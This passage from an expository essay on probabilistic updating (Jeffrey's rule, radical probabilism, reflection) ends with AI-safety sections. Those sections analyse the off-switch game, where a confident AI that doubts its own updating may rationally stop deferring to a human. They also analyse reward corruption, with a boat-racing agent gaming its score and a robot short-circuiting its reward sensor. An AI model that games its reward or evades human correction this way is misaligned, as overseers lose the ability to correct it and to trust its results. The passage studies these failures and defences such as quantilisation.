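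This is a good defence of the formula, and it also shows how an agent can get into the predicament Weisberg describes. Suppose the gardener's assistant checks the thermometer at night and writes "frost: 0.82" in a notebook without noting the source. In the morning the gardener hears that the thermometer was faulty. Unless she can find out whether the assistant relied on it, she doesn't know whether to change the entry. A person or machine that stores conclusions and discards their sources will often be in this position. Huber grants that the paradox may affect when one can apply Jeffrey's rule, though not whether the rule is valid.

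Lisa Cassell's *Higher-Order Beliefs and the Undermining Problem for Bayesianism* places the missing information in the observer's beliefs about her own beliefs. An observer who responds sensibly to the news about the tint presumably believes that her confidence in "red" came from how the bean looked. Cassell argues that Weisberg's problem disappears once the description of the agent includes such beliefs, even if the rule stays rigid. An agent who can undo her updates therefore needs to model herself as well as the bean and the light.

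That is a substantial demand, though Weisberg seems to want something similar. Miller reports that Weisberg, in conversation, concludes that Bayesians should replace the purely subjective version of their theory with one in which agents update directly on perceptual states, which is a milder conclusion than the one he draws in print.

### A doubt about the look

Under the four-cell repair, the observer updates directly on how the bean looks, rather than on its colour. A holist can raise the same doubt about how it looks. Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* describes an observer, Sabeen, who sees a cube that appears red and updates on the proposition that it *appears* red. She then gets evidence that a rogue neuroscientist has given her a drug that makes her a bad judge of how colours appear to her. Before the experience, whether she had been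 drugged and how the cube appeared were independent for her, and by the proof above they still are after the update, so if she was 95 per cent sure that the cube appeared red, she remains 95 per cent sure after getting the evidence about the drug.

She could add the drug to her partition and base her update on how the cube *appeared to appear*, but the holist can think of a drug that would cast doubt on that as well. Gallow says that her change only "moves the bump in the carpet". Miller makes the related point that appealing to appearances is a full answer only if nothing can undermine beliefs about how things seem and all undermining works through such beliefs.

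It is doubtful whether a person can be wrong about how a colour appears to her, and Gallow does not insist that she can. But people often misread instruments. The gardener treats "the display shows 28" as her evidence, and then discovers that she wasn't wearing her glasses. This discovery lowers her confidence by the right amount if she had allowed for misreading, but can't lower it if she had treated the number as certain. She can correct for any doubt she included in the model, but it is an open question whether the list of doubts has to end in something she simply trusts.

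### Evidence that depends on a theory

Gallow proposes a new rule, based on the idea that an experience may give different evidence depending on which background theory is true. Suppose Sabeen assigns probability 0.9 to normal lighting and 0.1 to a trick light that can make the cube appear any colour. She thinks the cube is equally likely to be red or green, and that the trick light is equally likely to make it appear either colour. The cube looks red to her. If the lighting is normal, she learns from this that the cube is red, but if it is a trick light, she learns nothing about the cube.

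Expressing this as a single proposition, "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", and conditioning on it gives Sabeen the wrong probability for trick lighting. The proposition rules out only normal lighting with a green cube, which had a probability of 0.45. After rescaling, her probability for red is about 0.91, but her probability for trick lighting rises from 0.1 to 0.18. It shouldn't rise, because a trick light was no more likely than a normal one to produce a red appearance. An experience of green would have had the same effect, so Sabeen could foresee, before looking, that her confidence in normal lighting would fall. Gallow shows how a bookmaker could profit from this by selling her a $110 bet on normal lighting for $99 beforehand and buying it back for $90 afterwards.

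Gallow's rule instead divides her probabilities by theory and applies to each part only the evidence that she has if that theory is true. If the theories t₁, t₂ and so on form a partition, and theory tᵢ makes her evidence eᵢ, then:

new P(A) = the sum over i of P(A given tᵢ and eᵢ) × P(tᵢ)

For Sabeen this gives a probability of 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 for red. Her probability for trick lighting stays at 0.1. If she later learns that the lighting is a trick, only the trick-lighting case remains, and her probability for red falls back to 0.5.

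In this form, the rule never changes the probability of a theory, which would be a serious mistake with the jellybean. Suppose, for simplicity, that beans always look their true color in plain light. The rule then gives red a probability of 1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.82, whereas conditioning on the bean looking red gives 0.100/0.280, or about 0.36. Red beans are rare and a tint makes every bean look red, so the bean's appearance should make her more suspicious of the light, but the rule leaves the probability of a tint at 0.2.

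Gallow anticipates this problem and extends the rule so that theories that share part of the evidence gain or lose probability according to how well they predicted that part. The evidence under both "plain" and "tinted" includes that the bean looked red, which had a probability of 0.28 overall and of 1 under a tint. This multiplies the tint's probability by 1/0.28, raising it from 0.2 to about 0.71. The rule then gives red a probability of 1 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.71, or about 0.36, the same as ordinary conditioning.

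The extended rule differs from ordinary conditioning when some theory, such as the drug hypothesis, implies that the bean didn't even look red. The rule leaves that theory's probability unchanged and redistributes the remaining probability among the others. This seems reasonable for a drug that scrambles judgements at random, but wrong for one known to make people judge that everything appears red, since Sabeen's judgement should then make her suspect that drug in particular.

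Both Huber and *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* point out that Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's rule. In Sabeen's case, Jeffrey's rule gives the same result if she puts weight 0.9 on "normal and red", 0 on "normal and green", and 0.1 on "trick light". Huber shows that the extended version of Gallow's rule is also an instance of Jeffrey's. Gallow's claim to have replaced Jeffrey's rule therefore fails, but Gallow's rule is still a useful method for choosing the inputs to Jeffrey's.

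If Sabeen applies Gallow's rule to one experience after another, the result can depend on which came first. Gallow avoids this by having her keep her original probabilities and a complete record of what each experience would show under each theory. Whenever she learns something new, she combines the whole record and applies it to the original probabilities in a single step. The order then no longer affects the result, so an agent with a perfect memory can escape Weisberg's dilemma. But Gallow says that the experience fixes the link between the theories and the evidence, and that Sabeen need not have any beliefs about this link, so the rule cannot correct the link if it is wrong.

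### Learning that something is true, and how

All these replies keep rigidity and change the rule's inputs, whereas Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, gives up rigidity. In Yablo's example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and the observer learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. The prior probability of this was 3/4, so strict conditionalization multiplies the probability of every case in which it holds by 4/3. The probability that Al's and Betty's coins both landed heads becomes 1/3, and the probability of three heads becomes 1/6.

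These figures are right if she learned of it from a sign that said only that the two coins hadn't both landed tails. Suppose instead she saw one of the two coins land heads, but couldn't tell whose it was and didn't see the other. The unseen coin has an even chance of heads, so the probability that both landed heads is 1/2, and the probability of three heads is 1/4. In both cases she is certain of the same proposition, "Al's or Betty's coin landed heads", but she reached it in different ways. Yablo's *active conditioning* therefore lets an experience change the relative probabilities of the outcomes compatible with the proposition learned, as well as the probability of the proposition itself.

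The example also suggests that an observer's update can be undermined when she learns she was wrong about the channel, even if the evidence it delivered still stands. Suppose she thinks she saw one of the two coins land heads, then learns that she only saw the sign. She remains certain that at least one coin landed heads, but her probability that both did should drop from 1/2 to 1/3.

A defender of strict conditionalization can get the same figures by describing the evidence more fully. The probability that both coins landed heads is 1/2 given "the coin on the left landed heads" and 1/3 given "the two coins did not both land tails". Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with adding the circumstances of learning to the evidence. The objection is that people may respond to those circumstances without being able to state them and reason from them, much as Jeffrey's listener responded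 to the voice. An agent using Yablo's rule doesn't have to state them, but she does need the probability that she saw each coin, and if she is wrong about that, her conclusions will be wrong too.

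## Whether some input has to be taken as certain

The gardener who misread the display without her glasses could have protected herself by conditioning on something more modest, such as "I seemed to see 28". Strict conditionalization lets her choose a proposition as modest as she likes, but she has to be certain of whatever she conditions on. Jeffrey's position, *radical probabilism*, is that rational beliefs need no foundation of certainties. He called the opposing view *dogmatic probabilism*.

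Abram Demski defended a version of Jeffrey's position in 2020, partly through an imaginary dialogue between Jeffrey and a dogmatist. The dogmatist has glimpsed a cloth in dim light and is 80 per cent sure that it is red. Jeffrey asks him to name one thing he is certain of. The dogmatist offers the experience of looking at cloth, but it may not have been cloth. He is certain that he had *some* experience, but that doesn't favour red over any other colour. He then proposes the signals from the light-sensitive cells in his eyes. But the retina processes those signals before passing them on, the optic nerve adds noise, and the brain processes the result again. Demski's Jeffrey concludes that if any observation in the brain were fully certain, the nerves leading away from it would soon reduce its certainty to 99 or 90 per cent.

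### Where the program begins

The dogmatist has a better answer when the agent is a machine. The camera and its connection to the computer may be unreliable, but some string of bits eventually enters the program that does the updating. The program can assign probability 1 to having received those bits while remaining uncertain about what caused them.

One of Demski's readers turned this into a procedure. For an observation A, the program conditions on A*, the proposition that it received a message reporting A. Its likelihoods allow for everything that could produce the message when A is false.

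Suppose the greenhouse thermometer sends its readings to a computer by radio, and the link swaps "below zero" and "above zero" 2 per cent of the time. With the thermometer's earlier likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.05, the message "below zero" arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884 if there is frost and 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.068 if there isn't. The message raises the probability of frost from a prior of 0.2 to about 0.76, whereas seeing "below zero" on the display itself would raise it to about 0.82.

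This also answers the argument about nerves. A noisy nerve can pass on a definite signal that is right 99 per cent of the time, rather than a probability of 99 per cent, and the next stage can condition on having received that signal.

Demski replied that the agent's probabilities must then explicitly cover all the machinery between the world and the message. The usual guarantees about learning also require realizability, so the agent's model would have to be larger than the world that contains the agent. The reader thought modelling another stretch of channel differed only in degree, but found the point about realizability convincing. Both judgements seem right. A link that garbles 2 per cent of messages adds one number to the model, but conditioning on A* gives no protection if the link fails in a way nobody foresaw.

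The program itself can also go wrong after the message has arrived. The dogmatist would leave this to engineers, because a program that tried to reason about all its own hardware failures would never finish. Engineers can run each computation on separate machines and compare the results. If each of three machines independently gets a yes-or-no answer wrong 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

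Demski's Jeffrey says that this error-checking is then part of the agent's rational machinery. He suggests attaching a confidence to each result, so that the agent can repeat a computation only when the answer matters. With even prior odds, two matching answers from these machines would be right with odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1. But if the machines share a programming error, the second answer adds nothing, like a second glance by the same candle. The part of the system that compares the answers can also fail.

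Neither side gets rid of the boundary where incoming signals become evidence. A radical probabilist's machine has one too, because a camera doesn't supply likelihoods unless somebody has designed it to. Demski admits this. He likes Jeffrey's idea of doing away with the boundary but has not seen Jeffrey provide a way to do it.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

Demski gives up strict conditionalization mainly because of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the results of computations that the agent hasn't finished, rather than because of unreliable senses. For example, a quick test may show that a number is very likely to be prime, even though the agent has received no new information from outside. Demski says that the agent can't always treat such a change in belief as conditioning on an observation whose likelihoods it already had.

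The standard betting argument for conditionalization doesn't cover these changes, because it assumes that the bookmaker knows how the agent will update. If she has a plan for responding to each possible piece of evidence, he can exploit any plan that violates rigidity, but he can't do this if she has no plan because she hasn't finished thinking. Demski concludes that almost any single change of mind can be rational, as long as it doesn't raise a probability from zero.

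A long series of changes is more constrained. The gardener whose thermometer reads at random swings forever between being nearly sure that it's hot and nearly sure that it isn't. When her probability of heat is 0.05, a bookmaker can buy a £1 bet on heat from her for 5p, and when it reaches 0.95 he can sell the bet back to her for 95p. He can repeat this indefinitely. She doesn't see the danger because her model assigns zero probability to the swings going on forever.

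Demski therefore requires an agent's beliefs to settle down eventually, even if none of its hypotheses is true. He also wants them to be *calibrated*, so that about 80 per cent of the claims the agent considers 80 per cent likely turn out to be true. His model is *logical induction*, an algorithm designed so that no betting strategy a computer could run reasonably quickly can win unlimited money from it. He says he can't yet offer practical tools based on it. Logical induction would stop the swings in the gardener's beliefs, but beliefs can settle on a falsehood. A program may learn to predict a stuck display perfectly without learning anything about the temperature.

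### How any change can be made to look like evidence

One can describe nearly all of a radical probabilist's changes of mind as conditioning, which is surprising given how freely she may make them. Suppose a pill raises the gardener's probability of frost from 0.2 to 0.9. Dividing the new probabilities by the old gives 4.5 for frost and 0.125 for no frost, so the pill has the same effect as virtual evidence that favours frost by 36 to 1.

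The same method works for any number of propositions if the partition separates every combination of the things she has opinions about. It can then represent any change except one that raises a probability from zero.

A theorem that Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell published in 1982 does without virtual evidence. They looked for a larger space of possibilities in which the agent could have reached her new probabilities by strict conditionalization, a method now known as *superconditioning*. Such a space exists if and only if there is some number B such that no possibility becomes more than B times as probable as before. With finitely many possibilities, this again rules out only raising a probability from zero. In the gardener's case B can be 4.5, and one can add an imaginary bell that always rings if there is frost and rings with probability 1/36 if there isn't. Conditioning on the bell gives

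P(frost given the bell) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/36) = 0.9

But she heard no bell. The bell's likelihoods were calculated from her new probabilities, so they can't be a reason for those probabilities. Demski makes the same point about virtual evidence, arguing that one can always describe an update so that it fits Bayes's rule, but that this is different from using the rule to work out what to believe.

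*Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) gives a stronger test, which considers all the beliefs the agent might end up with instead of only the ones she reaches. Huttegger proves that a larger space can represent them all as conditioning on the cells of one partition if and only if her prior is a weighted average of them. If the gardener may end up with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for frost, her prior of 0.2 passes, with weights of 1/8 and 7/8. If the pill will leave her at either 0.9 or 0.6, no weighted average of the two equals 0.2, so no evidence could have produced that pair of possible beliefs.

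The test can therefore detect a process that always pushes her beliefs upwards, but not a pill that randomly leaves her credence at 0.9 or 0.1, because the test requires only that suitable weights *exist*. Huttegger accordingly treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning, and gives an example in which an agent will end up in one of two belief states, each of which makes her 90 per cent sure that she is in the other. If her prior is a weighted average of the two, the change passes the test, even though both states are obviously defective.

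He still thinks that superconditioning narrows the gap between the two sides. The philosopher David Lewis held that an ideal agent, who never mistakes her evidence, always conditionalizes, and that Jeffrey's advice is for fallible people. Huttegger's theorem shows when a Jeffrey conditionalizer has an ideal counterpart who reaches the same beliefs by conditioning on propositions that the Jeffrey conditionalizer can't express. Brian Skyrms imagined a machine that works this way. Its engineer sees only shifting probabilities, while the machine conditionalizes in a lower-level machine language.

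### Labels that describe nothing

Schwarz proposes building such a lower level deliberately. He gives his mushroom-hunting robot a set of bare labels, one for each possible signal from its camera, in addition to propositions about the world. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the corresponding label and conditionalizes on it. He uses labels because a signal shouldn't make the robot certain of anything about mushrooms, and the robot need not know any electrochemistry.

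He calls the labels *imaginary* propositions, by analogy with imaginary numbers, and they need not be true or false. Their probabilities represent how the robot would change its beliefs about the world if a given signal arrived. If an engineer replaces the camera with one that produces different electrical signals, she may need only to match the new signals to the old labels.

Suppose the robot thinks a cloth is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and gives a particular label a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is either of the other colours. When the label comes up, the robot's probability for green rises to 1/2, and its probabilities for red and blue fall to 1/4 each. For propositions about the world, this is a Jeffrey update with those three probabilities as inputs. Jeffrey left the source of such inputs unexplained, but here they come from conditioning on the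 label.

They also deal with the repeated glance that undermined Field's law. After the first look, the robot expects the same label if it looks again from the same place, so the second look barely changes its opinion of the colour. This works only if the robot started with sensible probabilities for sequences of labels, which Schwarz says his model doesn't guarantee.

The proposal gives the dogmatist the certainty he wants without a special class of facts about which the agent can't be wrong. The label makes no claim about the world, so a broken camera can't make it false. The robot can allow for a dirty lens, a loose cable or a wrongly assigned label when it sets how probable each label is in each state of the world. This does not cover a fault that alters the robot's probabilities after the label has arrived.

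### When the updating itself may fail

A drug, a failing memory or a damaged chip can change an agent's beliefs directly. Whether she should expect to trust her later beliefs is the subject of the *reflection principle*, which Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen introduced in the 1980s. In one form it is:

P(A given that my later probability for A will be r) = r

If she averages over all the values that r might take, she gets a second principle:

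P(A) = the expected value of my later probability for A

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. The property holds for the gardener when she is about to read a thermometer she understands. She has a 22 per cent chance of a reading below zero, which would raise her probability of frost from 0.2 to about 0.82, and a 78 per cent chance of a reading above zero, which would lower it to about 0.03. Either reading will change her probability, but the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is still 0.2.

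Demski gives a betting argument for the second principle. Suppose her probability of frost is 0.2 today, and she expects it to average 0.5 tomorrow. A bookmaker buys from her, for 20p, a ticket that pays £1 if there is frost. He also sells her, for 50p, a ticket that pays tomorrow's probability in pounds. Tomorrow he pays her that amount on the second ticket and sells her the first one back for the same amount, so he makes 30p whatever her new probability is and whether or not there is frost.

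If she knows that a pill will make her sure of frost, she is open to this trick. But she should avoid the bookmaker rather than raise her probability of frost today, because the pill has nothing to do with the weather. The probability of frost is still 0.2, given that she will be sure of it tomorrow. The principle also fails when she expects to forget something. She may be certain today that the heater was on at noon and expect to be only 50 per cent sure of it in a month, but this is no reason to doubt it now.

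Huttegger names forgetting, manipulation and misinformation as the usual sources of trouble, and says that writers often restrict the principle to cases in which the agent gains information. The agent can't use the restricted principle to tell whether a given change was a gain in information or an effect of the pill.

A hardware fault can be less obvious than a pill. Suppose a greenhouse computer normally updates correctly, but 5 per cent of the time a memory fault stores 0.82 as the probability of frost, whatever the thermometer showed. Before the reading comes in, the computer can work out how far it should trust a stored value of 0.82:

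P(frost given that it stores 0.82) = (0.95 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.22 + 0.05) ≈ 0.70

Here 0.18 is the probability of frost together with a reading below zero, and 0.22 is the total probability of any reading below zero. The average stored value is also too high, about 0.23 instead of 0.2. The computer's memory is in effect another observation channel, and a stored belief is a reading from it.

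Given that the stored value is 0.82 *and no fault has occurred*, the probability of frost is still 0.82. This is roughly the kind of trust Demski recommends. His radical probabilist trusts what she would conclude by reasoning she considers sound, but not whatever she will believe next, since a mind-altering pill could interrupt that reasoning. Similarly, a logical inductor comes to trust its own algorithm as mathematically defined, but not whatever probabilities the computer running it produces after a cosmic ray has hit the chip.

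To apply this advice, an agent has to know which process she trusts and whether a given belief came from it. Demski says that people have no clean specification of their own thinking and don't know exactly what would count as a disruption. When a reader asked how this selective trust follows from the axioms of radical probabilism, Demski answered that it doesn't, but that he considers it the sensible interpretation of them. Conversation, reading and drugs all change beliefs from outside, and the axioms don't determine which of these changes to accept.

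Even an agent that knows the process may be unable to check it. The greenhouse computer can plan in advance to correct its stored 0.82 to 0.70, but it can make the correction only with parts of its memory and processor that the fault hasn't affected. An agent can therefore assign a probability below 1 to every proposition about the world, including propositions about its own circuits, and still depend on some of those circuits working.

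### Deferring to a human when one's own updating is in doubt

Doubts of this kind affect a well-known AI safety argument from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action to a human, who then approves it or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. If the human approves exactly those actions that are good for her, proposing the action has at least as high an expected value as either of the robot's other options.

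In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains the argument with Stuart Russell's example of Rob, a robot that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with a probability of 60 per cent, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average. If she doesn't approve, nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

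This resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. Good assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization. Neth doubts that an advanced AI would be certain of this. Both exact and approximate conditionalization are NP-hard, so even a powerful machine may have to take shortcuts. A machine that understands it is a physical object will also realize that its updating mechanism can break. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent with such doubts can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

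A variant of the hotel example shows why. Suppose Rob is more confident, and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so there is little to gain by asking. Now suppose that with probability d Rob's updating fails and makes it take "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes". Asking is then worth

(1 − d) × 40.5 + d × 0.1 × (−5) = 40.5 − 41d

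This falls below 40 once d is above about 1.2 per cent, and Rob then expects to do better by not hearing Alice's answer.

Neth gets the same threshold of about 1.2 per cent from a different fault, in which Rob updates perfectly but Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, because she is lying or deceiving herself or because a noisy channel garbles what she says. Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, as an agent that doubts its own updating might, as long as it is free to decide what to do afterwards. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob thinks after a "no" that there is a 16 per cent chance that she wants the hotel. Booking it gains 45 on average if she wants it and loses 5 on average if she doesn't, so Rob books it anyway. An agent that doubts only the channel may therefore listen and then ignore what it hears.

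How much this matters depends on how sure Rob was beforehand. In the first version, where the value ranged from −40 to 60, Rob would stop asking only if the same sort of error occurred more than 30 per cent of the time. Deference is fragile mainly when the robot is already confident, which is also when a human most needs to be able to stop it if it is wrong.

Neth accepts that an AI might defer most of the time, but notes that a single failure could have irreversible consequences. He also argues that designers who give up the assumption of certain conditionalization face a dilemma, because strong assumptions may not hold for real machines and weak ones may not be enough to prove anything useful. Agents with imprecise probabilities, which the third view recommends, can also prefer to avoid free information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*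 (2025), which studies related models of AI assistance, accepts that an AI might not update in a Bayesian way, or might not update at all, when it learns what people prefer, and treats this as an open problem.

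## Whether readings alone can reveal corruption

Even an agent that updates perfectly may lack the evidence to tell a sound channel from a corrupt one. If a gardener's heating keeps her greenhouse at exactly the temperature where her thermometer might be stuck, the readings will be the same whether or not it is stuck. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how far this problem extends when the channel is a reward signal.

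In one of the paper's examples, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets again and again, while losing every race. In another, an imaginary house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

### True reward and observed reward

Their model extends the *Markov decision process*, the standard description of a machine that learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of *states* and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a *true reward* between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want, but the agent receives only the *observed reward*:

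observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

C is the *corruption function*. In an uncorrupted state it returns the true reward, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The channel's reliability can therefore depend on the state. The model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that C never changes, so only the reward is in doubt.

Everitt and colleagues compare two agents, each with a prior over the environments it might be in. The first, a *score-maximiser*, chooses actions to maximise its expected total observed reward. The second, here called the *Bayesian agent*, tries to maximise its expected total true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. If both learn that the shower probably inflates the observed reward, the score-maximiser will still go there, while the Bayesian agent will stay away.

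An agent's regret here is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Its *worst-case regret* is its highest regret in any possible environment.

### Every environment has a reversed twin

Suppose first that the agent cannot rule out any true rewards or any corruption function. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent has seen so far. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in this case, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

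The proof pairs each environment with a twin in which a state's true reward is 1 − x instead of x. The twin's corruption function first undoes this reversal and then applies the original corruption, so each state has the same observed reward in both environments. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. If its true reward over t steps totals G in the original, it totals t − G in the twin.

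Let M be the most that any policy could earn in the original and m the least. The most that any policy could earn in the twin is t − m. Therefore:

regret in the original = M − G

regret in the twin = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. The worst possible policy in the original environment also has regret M − m, so the theorem follows from choosing the original environment that makes M − m largest.

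Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 per step, and the kitchen, where it observes 0. Either both readings are right or both are reversed. If it spends 70 steps in the shower, it falls 30 short of the maximum reward if the readings are right and 70 short if they are reversed. If it divides its time equally, it falls 50 short in both cases, and no policy has a better worst case.

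With more than two rooms, the robot's worst-case regret is higher than the theorem's factor of one half suggests. If the robot can move freely among ten rooms, it spends at most a tenth of its time in at least one of them. Any set of readings is compatible with that room having a true reward of 1 and all the others 0, so the robot's worst-case regret is at least 90 per cent of the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues say that the theorem is unsurprising, since a signal that could have undergone any distortion has no connection with the truth. But the theorem applies to every learner, regardless of its updating rule or computing power. For a Bayesian, the Bayes factor between an environment and its twin is always 1, so their odds never change from the prior odds. An agent that does well must therefore rely on some assumption about the corruption.

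### Few corrupt states and many good ones

The observed reward can be far from the true one, as it is in the lagoon and the shower, so Everitt and colleagues limit how many states can be corrupt rather than how much the two rewards can differ. The designers may have made some states safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt.

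They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach any state from any other and stay there. High true rewards are common among the risky states. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of them have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even under these conditions, both agents can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose a greenhouse computer can run any of five ventilation programs. A sensor gives each program a score, which never varies, and the computer considers three possibilities:

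| Program | Score | True reward if all scores are right | True reward if A and E are corrupt | True reward if A and D are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

A score-maximiser tries all five programs and settles on E. If A and E are corrupt, it earns 0.2 per step when it could have earned 1, a regret of 0.8 per step forever.

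A Bayesian agent may doubt the perfect score. Suppose it gives the three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, in the order of the table. The expected true reward of E is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.64, and that of D is 0.77, the highest of the five. The agent therefore settles on D. But if A and D are the corrupt ones, it also earns 0.2 a step, and no later score will make it switch.

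The general proof works in the same way. Let there be n risky states, with rewards spaced evenly from 1/n to 1. After exploring, the agent settles on a favourite state. If this state has the lowest reading, suppose that all the readings are right, so that the agent earns 1/n when it could have earned 1. Otherwise, suppose that the favourite has a true reward of 1/n and that the state with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1. This environment gives the same readings, only two of its states are corrupt, and it has at least as many good states as the readings suggest. The agent stays with its favourite, and its average regret per step tends to

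1 − 1/n

This is 0.9 with ten risky states and 0.99 with a hundred. The proof for the Bayesian agent requires a prior with a single most probable state, which nearly every prior has.

In the greenhouse example, one corrupt score would not be enough. If A's score was right and D or E also had a true reward of 0.2, two of the five programs would have that reward, but the assumption about high rewards allows only one.

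### What the Bayesian agent got wrong

The Bayesian agent chose correctly given its prior, because running D had an expected regret of 0.23 a step and every other program had a higher one. If the same computer ran many greenhouses, and the three possibilities occurred with their prior probabilities, no other policy would earn more on average. The regret of 0.8 would occur in only 5 per cent of the greenhouses, but the theorem uses that figure because worst-case regret ignores how probable each environment is.

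The theorem also shows only that *some* classes of environments are this bad. Its proof would work against any agent that predictably settles on one state, whether or not the agent uses Bayes's rule.

It does refute the idea that an agent is safe from corrupt rewards if it treats them as evidence and not as the goal. Whether the Bayesian agent does well here depends on the 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, which the scores can never correct. If the designers had little basis for those figures, it isn't very reassuring that the agent chose correctly by them.

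### Choosing at random among good scores

The proof relies on the agent having one predictable favourite, so the agent can protect itself by choosing at random. Suppose the greenhouse computer tosses a coin to choose between D and E, then sticks with that choice. Under its own prior, it expects to earn about 0.71 a step instead of 0.77. But its worst expected regret over the three possibilities falls from 0.8 to 0.5, because at most one of the two programs is corrupt.

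The general form of this idea is *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A *quantilising agent* chooses at random among the options that score well, instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem this addresses with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

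In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At most q of the qualifying states are corrupt, and at worst these have a true reward of 0. Each of the others has a true reward of at least δ. If K states qualify, the expected true reward per step is therefore at least

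δ × (1 − q/K)

High rewards are common by assumption, so K is at least (1 − δ) × |S|, where |S| is the total number of states. (The formula treats all of them as risky.) A high threshold δ makes the sound states better but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives:

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Largest possible average regret |
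|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common, and the designers need to know roughly how common it is to set the threshold. Choosing at random helps only because agents tend to prefer corrupt states. If faults occurred at random, regardless of the states' readings, choosing at random would have no advantage.

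The effect of randomising also depends on whether the agent randomises over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to a sound state with a reward of nearly 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that usually takes the action it rates highest and sometimes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of choosing the sound one.

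Most real tasks don't allow an agent to stay in one good state, so Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantilising agent, which picks among policies that get their rewards from different sets of states. They say it needs too much data and computation to be practical, and its guarantee is often weak. They speculate that quantilisation would sacrifice little reward in the boat race, because circling scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy. An agent that gave up this extra reward could choose among many ways of winning.

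### The test on a grid

Everitt and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 squares. One square was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty squares had 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with *Q-learning*, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action and here took a random action 10 per cent of the time. These are the average rewards per step after a million steps, over 100 runs, with δ = 0.8 for the quantilising agent:

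| Goal squares | Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| 4 | Quantilising | 0.915 | 0.765 |
| 2 | Q-learning | 0.921 | 0.031 |
| 2 | Quantilising | 0.944 | 0.504 |
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| 1 | Quantilising | 0.979 | 0.049 |

With four goal squares, the two agents observed almost the same reward, but the quantilising agent's true reward was more than eighty times the other agent's. Its true reward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32, as one would expect of an agent that makes one random choice and keeps to it. Most runs ended on a goal square, but a few ended on the corrupt square, where the agent received no true reward.

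With a single goal square, the quantilising agent did hardly better than Q-learning. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because the grid doesn't meet its assumption that high rewards are common, but the result is still puzzling. An agent that chose evenly between the goal and the corrupt square should have earned about 0.45. The quantilising agent also did much better with δ = 0.2, earning 0.378, although the same squares should have qualified, since no square has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. The program in the experiment seems to have differed from the simple agent in the theorem, so its results support the bound only weakly.

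### Staying close to behaviour that people trust

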